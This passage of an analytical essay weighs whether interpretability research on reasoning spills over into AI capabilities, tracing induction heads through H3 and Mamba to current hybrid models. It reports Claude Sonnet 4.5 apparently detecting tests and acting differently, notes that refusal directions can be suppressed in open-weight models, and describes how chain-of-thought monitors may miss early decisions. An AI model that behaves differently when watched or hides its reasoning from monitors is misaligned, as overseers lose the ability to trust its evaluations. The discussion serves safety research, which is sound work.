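Stopping rules also differ technically from misuse probes. A misuse probe can score a prompt once, before the model answers, but a stopping rule has to score the reasoning as the model writes it, perhaps at every paragraph, and act on the result immediately. Kramár and colleagues studied only probes on users' inputs and left probes on the model's output to future work.

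### Practical obstacles

To stop a chain early, the engine has to take a vector from the right layer, run the probe and insert the end-of-thinking marker for one request while it continues with many others. Draft models and SpecExit show that engineers can do this. Steering is more awkward because it changes what the large model writes, so a draft model trained on unsteered text would probably guess wrong more often. Each wrong guess reduces the time that speculative decoding saves.

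The length of reasoning is a second difficulty. Kimi K2.5's chains of thought averaged 36,000 tokens on one set of olympiad problems. Google's team found that probes trained on short inputs did badly on long ones, and that training directly on long inputs raised the cost of training more than tenfold for similar results. Attention probes, which worked well for reading DeepSeek-R1's answers, raised too many false alarms on long inputs. The team got better results by using only the highest-scoring token for each part of the probe instead of a weighted average. This suits misuse detection, since the harmful part of a request may be short. It may not work for detecting whether an answer has settled, which is more likely to depend on the whole argument.

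When a model works as an agent, a stopping rule or steering vector changes reasoning that the model has to build on for the rest of the session. Moonshot warns that K3's output can become highly unstable if the software running it fails to pass back all of the model's earlier reasoning. The altered reasoning might do no harm, but nearly all published tests of probes and steering score single answers, so an operator would want to test whole sessions.

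Probes also need maintenance, because each is trained on one model's hidden states and its scores may no longer mean the same thing after an update. Moonshot's reports on K2.5 and K3 came out about five months apart, and the second model has a substantially different architecture. Each release would need newly labelled reasoning chains, a new probe and a new threshold. A company can't finish this work until the final model exists, which is when it is in a hurry to launch. A small team could manage it, and Google accepts a similar burden for its misuse probes, but it is unclear whether the saving would justify the work.

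Training for brevity avoids most of these problems. The developer does it once, as part of a process that has to happen anyway, and the resulting model runs on any engine. Outside companies that serve an open model benefit without installing anything, which matters to developers whose models run on many companies' machines.

A probe could adjust the amount of reasoning at each step of a conversation while leaving the cache of earlier text intact, but so can a sentence added to the newest message, which is what Anthropic recommends. Changing Claude's effort value mid-conversation forces the system to process the earlier text again, because the value is part of the prompt. That can be expensive. Moonshot charges ten times as much for uncached input to K3 as for cached input, and reports that more than 90% of input in coding work comes from the cache.

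### How much the silence tells

Bayes' rule shows how far a lack of mentions should lower one's belief that a lab uses an internal method. Let p be the belief before checking what the lab has published, and q the chance that the lab would say nothing even if it used the method. A lab that doesn't use the method will certainly not report using it, so the belief after finding no mention is

pq / (pq + 1 − p).

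Suppose p is 20%. The values of q below are guesses, chosen to show how the answer depends on a lab's habits and the size of the saving.

| Lab | q | Belief after silence |
|---|---|---|
| Publishes its recipes, large saving | 30% | 7% |
| Publishes its recipes, small saving | 80% | 17% |
| Keeps its recipes private | 95% | 19% |

DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Reflection have not reported efficiency savings from interpretability. This is fairly strong evidence against a saving large enough to publicize, but little evidence against a minor adjustment that saves 2%. The lack of such reports from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google is almost no evidence either way.

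Silence doesn't rule out adoption, even for the open developers. If each of the four had a 7% chance of using such a method and their choices were independent, there would still be a 25% chance that at least one of them was using one, down from 59% before looking. The true figure is probably lower, because these companies read one another's reports and copy what works, so their choices aren't independent.

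Any estimate of how likely closed labs are to use interpretability for efficiency in production depends almost entirely on how likely one thought it was to begin with. Google's experience with misuse probes supports a higher starting estimate, because the staff and much of the know-how are already there. But training for brevity usually saved more in tests than probes or steering did, and closed labs can train their models as they like. A starting estimate of 20% may therefore be too high, though the labs' silence doesn't justify going much below whatever starting estimate one chooses.

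## Whether research on reasoning spills over more than other interpretability

Capability spillover is progress in AI performance or cost that comes from research done for understanding or safety. For example, a finding about how models work may suggest a new architecture or training method, even if the lab never uses a probe and the finished product shows no sign of the finding. Spillover worries people who study models to make AI safer, because their work may speed up the development of the systems they are worried about.

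We need to compare research on how models reason, which looks like an obvious source of spillover, with other interpretability research. Some of that other research studies features, which are directions in the hidden states that represent concepts, and circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a small algorithm. Some studies safety properties, such as whether a model is deceiving its user or is about to refuse a request.

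| | How models reason | Features and circuits | Safety properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link to cost or performance | Direct: fewer tokens per answer | Indirect: ideas for new designs | Mostly through shared techniques |
| Time needed to measure a gain | Hours or days | Months or years | Often unclear |
| What has followed | Many papers, little sign of adoption | Some influence on architectures now in large models | Misuse probes, more reliable safety tests |
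| Value for safety | Shows when written reasoning is informative | Can reveal problems nobody was looking for | Direct |

### The case for worrying about reasoning research

Shortening the chain of thought directly lowers a large part of the cost of running a reasoning model, and the gain is easy to measure. A researcher can build a steering vector in minutes, run a benchmark and know the same day how many tokens it saves. Safety research rarely gets feedback that fast. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that safety may be harder to accelerate than capabilities because it is harder to measure. The paper is about AI systems doing research, but the same problem slows down human researchers.

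How much research spills over may also depend on its subject. In *The risk-reward tradeoff of interpretability research*, Elliot Mckernon and Justin Shovelain of the research group Convergence Analysis argue that studying an AI's values is much safer than studying its plans, because developers can use what they learn about its plans to make it plan better. Reasoning research is close to the study of plans. In a small example of this feedback, a model in Vitenko's training experiment learned to reason more briefly by copying steered solutions.

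However, developers can already get these savings in other ways. Length training, such as the recipe in *DLER*, needs no knowledge of a model's internals. A commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, a forum post about an earlier case of spillover, argues that if a goal is easy because there are many ways to reach it, one more way may not help at all. Shortening chains of thought seems to be that kind of goal. Developers also don't necessarily adopt a method once it is published, and those who describe their recipes credit training and architecture for their savings.

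Much of this work isn't strictly spillover either. SEAL, ASC and FlowSteer were built to save tokens, so they are efficiency research that happens to use hidden states. Such work would continue even if a safety researcher stopped publishing on reasoning.

Shortening reasoning can also save only so much, because nobody can remove the same tokens twice. If reasoning accounts for 80% of a model's cost and a probe removes another 10% of the reasoning, the total cost falls by 8%. A finding that showed how to make reasoning *better* would have no such limit. Most of the risk from reasoning research probably comes from findings of that kind, and token counts measure little of it.

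### From induction heads to H3

The best-documented case of spillover comes from research on circuits. In 2022, Catherine Olsson and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of induction heads, which let a model continue a sequence it has seen before. If "Ada Lovelace" appears in a text and "Ada" appears again later, an induction head finds the word that followed the earlier "Ada" and predicts "Lovelace".

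Continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the context takes at least two attention heads in different layers, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains. A head in an early layer records at each position which token came just before, so the position of "Lovelace" stores "Ada". The induction head, in a later layer, looks for a position where the stored token matches the current one and copies the token at that position. Olsson and colleagues observed that induction heads appear during a distinct phase of training, at the same time as a sharp rise in the model's ability to learn from its context.

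Attention is expensive because it compares each new token with every earlier one, so the total work grows with the square of the text's length. State space models avoid this by compressing everything they have read into a memory of fixed size:

x_i = A x_{i−1} + B u_i

y_i = C x_i + D u_i

Here u_i is the input at position i, x_i is the memory, y_i is the output, and training sets the matrices A, B, C and D. These models handled audio well but were clearly worse than attention at language.

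In *Hungry Hungry Hippos* (2022), Fu, Dao and colleagues tried to find out why by giving small models two artificial tasks. They cited Olsson and colleagues' argument that the ability to do such tasks accounts for most of the learning from context in transformers, the standard attention-based language models. In the induction-head task, the model has to recall which token followed a special marker. In associative recall, it reads pairs such as "a 2 c 4 b 3 d 1" and has to answer "2" when it sees "a" again. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

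| | Induction head | Associative recall |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 5.0 | 25.0 |
| S4D (state space model) | 35.6 | 86.0 |
| Gated State Spaces | 6.8 | 78.0 |
| H3 | 100.0 | 99.8 |
| Attention | 100.0 | 100.0 |

Fu and colleagues concluded that the existing state space models lacked two abilities. They couldn't reliably remember the token that followed a particular event, and they couldn't compare tokens at different places in the text. The new layer, H3, supplies both:

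output = Q ⊙ SSM_diag(SSM_shift(K) ⊙ V).

Q, K and V are three projections of the input, and ⊙ multiplies them element by element. SSM_shift is a short memory that holds the last few tokens, and SSM_diag is a long memory that can hold information for the rest of the text. In the example, when the model reads "2", the short memory still holds "a". The inner multiplication detects the "a" and passes "2" into the long memory. When "a" appears again, the outer multiplication detects the match and outputs the stored "2". H3 does roughly what an induction head does, without comparing every pair of tokens.

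The design also helped with real text. The next table gives the perplexity on web pages of models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token, so lower is better. An ordinary transformer scored 20.6.

| | No attention layers | Two attention layers |
|---|---|---|
| S4D | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 21.0 | 19.6 |

Without attention, H3 closed most of the gap between Gated State Spaces and the transformer. But its advantage over Gated State Spaces shrank from 3.0 points to 0.2 once both had two attention layers, presumably because those layers could do the recall themselves. This affects how much credit induction-head research deserves, because today's large models that use layers that need less compute than attention generally keep some attention too.

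A hybrid H3 model with 1.3 billion parameters generated text up to 2.4 times as fast as a transformer of similar size. That speed comes from the fixed-size memory, which state space models had before anyone drew on induction heads. The interpretability research gave model designers a reason to think that a particular weakness mattered, and a target for fixing it.

### What became of H3

Hyena, a 2023 architecture, kept H3's overall layout and replaced one of its main parts. According to *Interpretability Externalities Case Study*, the Hyena paper states that Hyena would not have been possible without research on the "mechanistic understanding of Transformers", including work by Olsson and colleagues.

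Mamba followed at the end of 2023. Its basic block combines the design of H3, which Tri Dao had also worked on, with another standard component (Gu and Dao, 2023, *Mamba*). Gu and Dao named the induction-heads task as one of two that guided their main idea, selection. Earlier state space models applied the same update to every token. Mamba calculates parts of the update from the current token, so it can store a name and ignore a filler word. It solved the induction-heads task on sequences of more than a million tokens. A 3-billion-parameter Mamba model matched transformers twice its size on language, and Mamba generated text about five times as fast as transformers of similar size.

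*Interpretability Externalities Case Study* presents H3 as a warning about publishing interpretability research, but says this type of architecture is unlikely to become the state of the art. One commenter, evidently the AI safety researcher Lawrence Chan, wrote that several papers had credited interpretability for an advance, but as far as he knew, none of those advances had contributed to a state-of-the-art model or had lasted as models grew.

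That objection no longer holds as stated, though it was reasonable in 2023. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) describes a 550-billion-parameter NVIDIA model that mixes Mamba layers with attention. Each step from induction heads through H3 and Mamba to this model is documented.

Moonshot built Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, on a related design called Kimi Delta Attention, according to the company's launch announcement, *Kimi K3*. This layer also keeps a fixed-size memory, and *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that it makes up three of every four attention layers. In July 2026, K3 ranked first on WebDev Arena, a blind comparison of coding models, ahead of every closed model, according to *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. K3.1 Pro, released in November, keeps all 69 of the Kimi Delta Attention layers and replaces the other 24 attention layers with a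 sparser kind, according to Raschka (2026) in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*. Alibaba's Qwen team uses the same three-to-one mix in a 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model, with a closely related layer called Gated DeltaNet.

Kimi Delta Attention shows how far the idea of recall has travelled. Simple linear attention stores a value v under a key k by adding to a memory matrix S:

S ← S + v kᵀ.

If the same key later arrives with a new value, the old one stays and the two blur together. The delta rule stores only the correction:

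S ← S + β(v − S k)kᵀ.

The term S k is what the memory currently returns for that key. If β is 1 and k has length 1, the updated memory returns exactly the new value. *Kimi Linear* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) added finer control over what the memory forgets. A 48-billion-parameter model that mixed this layer with full attention outperformed one that used only full attention under identical training. It also cut the memory needed for stored context by up to 75% and generated text up to six times as fast with a million tokens of context.

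It is harder to say how much of this is due to interpretability. *MDN* (2026), which proposes a rival layer, describes Kimi Delta Attention as specifically optimized for associative recall. That task is still a standard test, and *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention* (2026) uses a version with many pairs and several questions to investigate a weakness in prefix matching, the operation that induction heads perform. But *Hungry Hungry Hippos* credits the task to a 2016 paper by Jimmy Ba and colleagues, published six years before the induction-head study. Kimi Delta Attention also builds on Gated DeltaNet and the classical delta rule, and is much less closely linked to H3 than Mamba is.

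The Stanford linguist Potts (2025) writes in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* that the discovery of induction heads led to better state space models, but "helped motivate" would be safer, because engineers were already working on these models and would probably have noticed the recall problem anyway. The induction-head study may have brought the solution forward by some months, or hardly at all.

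Even a small share of the credit for an architecture could outweigh everything reasoning research has contributed, because an architecture affects so much computing. A rough measure of spillover is the saving, multiplied by the share of the field's computing that adopts it and by how much sooner it arrived because of the research. The figures here are invented.

| | Saving | Share of computing | Time brought forward | Product |
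|---|---|---|---|---|
| New architecture | 30% | 25% | 1 month | 0.075 months |
| Steering vector, beyond the best alternative | 5% | 1% | 9 months | 0.0045 months |

The architecture saves the equivalent of two days of the field's computing, about 17 times as much as the steering vector, which saves about three hours. The circuit research has no spillover if it did not bring the architecture forward, but with numbers like these, it needs to have saved engineers only about two days to match the steering vector.

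Other interpretability research may also have spilled over. Potts lists a 2013 method for seeing what an image classifier responds to, which its inventors used to build a better classifier, and a finding about vision transformers that led to improved versions. *HydraHead* (2026) uses the specialization of individual attention heads to guide where a model should use attention that needs less compute and where it should keep full attention. Broader definitions of interpretability add more examples. Mckernon and Shovelain include the discovery that DeepMind had been training its models on too little data for their size, which came from comparing training runs rather than from looking inside a network.

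### Features against simpler tools

Much of the research on features uses sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a network that learns to rewrite a hidden state h as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

h ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … , with most of the f's equal to zero.

Each direction d is a feature, and researchers try to work out what it represents by looking at the text that activates it. To steer with a feature, they add its direction to the hidden states. Steering with an ordinary vector works the same way and takes the same amount of compute, so a feature is useful for steering only if its direction is better than the ordinary vector's.

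Research on reasoning often doesn't spill over more than other interpretability. Neel Nanda leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind that spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda reports that sparse autoencoders performed worse than steering vectors and linear probes when the team already knew which concept it wanted to detect or change. He says they worked well when the team didn't understand a behaviour and needed possible explanations it might not have thought of.

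Everyone already knows they want brevity, and an ordinary steering vector for it is easy to build, so a dictionary of features has little to add. Nanda's comparison doesn't cover prompting or fine-tuning. But on some newer models, steering added little to a one-sentence request for concision, and on the older ones, training shortened reasoning far more than steering did. A feature that works less well than a steering vector would therefore probably work less well than prompting or fine-tuning too, at least for shortening reasoning.

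Sparse autoencoders are also less useful as engineering tools because, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, their results are sensitive to training settings and it can be unclear whether they have found the right features. The same survey describes induction heads as probably part of larger, distributed circuits, which is more complicated than the original account. H3's designers worked from a simple description of what the circuit does and built something that did it, without needing the more complicated account. For spillover from circuits, simple ideas that engineers can copy may matter more than complete explanations.

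### What safety research lends to other uses

Studying deception or refusal doesn't obviously make a model cheaper to run or smarter. The most useful recent example in Nanda's talk comes from tests of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared to behave perfectly in tests for misaligned behaviour, but it could often detect that it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers took the difference between the hidden states for prompts like "you're in a test" and "you are talking to a real user", and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then seemed to stop responding as if it were in a test, which made the results more informative.

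This didn't lower anyone's token bill, but the method is almost identical to SEAL's. An engineer who works out how to find cleaner directions, or how strongly to apply them, helps both people testing for deception and people cutting costs. Similarly, a team that learns to run misuse probes with little compute has learned much of what it would need to run a probe for early exit.

Some findings can also be used for the opposite purpose. A vector that makes a model less aware of being tested could make it more aware if someone added it instead of subtracting it. One commenter on *Interpretability Externalities Case Study* worried that research into when models show awareness of their situation might help someone strengthen that awareness. Another replied that ordinary behavioural tests would probably be an easier way to do so. Similarly, anyone who knows which direction produces refusals can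 try to suppress it in an open-weight model. That would be misuse rather than a gain in performance, although a company might also use the direction to stop its model refusing harmless requests.

The benefit to safety is easier to see now than it was in 2025. In August of that year, Potts had no success story to cite. When GPT-4o became excessively flattering, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the training and the system prompt. As far as the public knows, interpretability played no part. The Claude tests and Google's misuse probes at least partly make up for that lack of examples, and both use simple tools rather than a full account of how the model works.

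### One probe, two uses

*Reasoning Theater* is a clear case of reasoning research that serves both efficiency and safety. Two of its authors began the project in a mentoring programme for AI alignment research. The project produced a probe that can end reasoning early and can also show whether the written reasoning reveals what the model has already settled on.

Both uses start from the probe's confidence in the answer it reads from the hidden states. Early exit needs only this confidence, but oversight also requires checking whether someone reading only the text could identify the answer. Boppana and colleagues gave another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, the chain of thought up to the same point and asked which answer the reasoning had reached. It could reply "N/A" if the text didn't make this clear. When the probe can identify the final answer well before this monitor can, they call the reasoning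 performative.

For example, on a question about the meaning of "New World Order", the probe predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer with over 90% confidence before the reasoning began. The model still wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's confidence stayed the same. On a question about Python, the probe first predicted an answer that was right for Python 2. At step 38 the model identified the question as being about Python 3, and the text and the probe's prediction changed together.

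To measure the difference across many questions, they compared how fast the probe's and the monitor's accuracy grew along the chain. A gap near zero between the two rates means that the text reveals the answer about as fast as the hidden states do.

| | MMLU (mostly recall) | GPQA Diamond (harder) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

On easy questions, then, much of the writing comes after the decision. On hard ones, DeepSeek-R1's text kept pace with its hidden states, while GPT-OSS was somewhere in between. (GPT-OSS wrote few steps, which makes its figures noisier.)

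Expressions of doubt reflected the model's uncertainty more than this might suggest. Boppana and colleagues found that on MMLU, DeepSeek-R1 backtracked, reconsidered or had a sudden realization in 2.0% of steps in chains where the probe was highly confident throughout, compared with 4.5% in the others. The abstract's claim that such moments occur "almost exclusively" where the probe shows large shifts is too strong for a twofold difference. The researchers also found that these expressions sometimes followed a change in the probe and sometimes preceded it.

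A safety monitor that reads only the chain of thought may detect a model's decision late. If a model could settle on a harmful action as early as it settles on an exam answer, the first pages of its reasoning might not reveal it. The experiment doesn't show that this happens, since the hidden information was a multiple-choice answer, and reaching an answer before writing out the working isn't deception. The monitor could also give no answer, which widens the gap at the start of easy questions.

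The value for oversight, like the token savings, should be compared with what black-box methods could have achieved. Trial answers showed a similar pattern to the probe, with gaps of 0.505 on MMLU and 0.010 on GPQA Diamond for DeepSeek-R1. Someone without access to hidden states could therefore have discovered performative reasoning by interrupting the model. The probe's advantage is that it can be run on every step of every conversation with little computation, which matters more for continuous monitoring than for a one-off study.

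With early exit, saving compute mostly doesn't conflict with safety. Early exit removes text written after the model has settled on its answer, which is the least useful text for monitoring how the model decided. On hard questions, where the text is informative, a well-designed stopping rule would keep more of it.

### Whether to publish

Before H3 provided an example, some people already worried, mostly in theory, that interpretability research could advance capabilities. In 2023, partly because of H3, Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan asked in *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research* whether such findings could advance capabilities faster than alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. They concluded that it depends on the finding, and recommended publishing low-risk work widely but first showing work with high capability potential to a few trusted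 people. They saw little risk in probing, which rarely has major implications, and more in basic insights that could change how people build or train models.

Hobbhahn and Chan knew of very few capability gains from interpretability, but didn't find this very reassuring. The tools may have been too weak to help anyone, in which case better tools would help both capabilities and safety. Hobbhahn and Chan also expected a few findings to account for most of the impact, so a run of harmless papers would be poor evidence that the next one is harmless.

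Nate Soares, who advocates caution about advanced AI, would ideally like a large interpretability community that shares its findings freely among its members, keeps them from everyone else and promises not to use them to advance capabilities. Soares expects that if the field succeeds enough to matter, it will find serious capability improvements before it makes AI safe. One commenter on Hobbhahn and Chan's post thought that publishing Anthropic's work on transformer circuits had probably been harmful, because it inspired Hyena and because far more people work on capabilities than on alignment. Nanda replied that the work could also draw many researchers into useful safety research.

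Stephen Casper, another safety researcher who commented on the post, saw almost no problem in the record. He suspected that much of the field was of little use to engineers for either purpose. He said that training on human feedback, which also had roots in alignment research, was changing the world far more than interpretability. H3's descendants have weakened the claim that interpretability has had no effect on leading models, though how much it has contributed is still arguable.

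Some spillover may also be desirable, because companies have a reason to keep building models that people can understand if those models are more profitable. If understanding is never profitable, companies may give up the understanding they have, for instance by letting models reason in hidden states that nobody can read instead of in words. Amodei's hope of turning interpretability into a commercial advantage fits this view. But this argument supports only methods whose profit depends on understanding. A steering vector that removes expressions of doubt from a chain of thought saves money without making the model easier to understand, and it may leave less for an overseer to read.

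Nanda thought that choosing the right research mattered more than deciding what to publish, and in 2023 hoped the field wouldn't come to admire people for making "a number go up". Nanda's later, pragmatic approach asks researchers to test their ideas on measurable tasks, but those tasks are meant to stand in for safety problems. A token count is the kind of number that can distract a field. Efficiency researchers also use probes and steering vectors, which are among the tools that interpretability researchers kept after the pragmatic turn, so safety research now differs from capability research more in its choice of task than in its choice of method.

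Keeping most reasoning research secret would achieve little. Anyone who wants shorter chains of thought can already use public training recipes, and withholding a probe would mainly keep outside researchers from using it to check when written reasoning is informative. A result like that in *Reasoning Theater* therefore seems well worth publishing. Hobbhahn and Chan's caution applies better to a finding that explains why some reasoning succeeds in enough detail for a developer to train a model that solves problems it couldn't solve before. Researchers would have good reason to show such a finding to a few trusted colleagues first.
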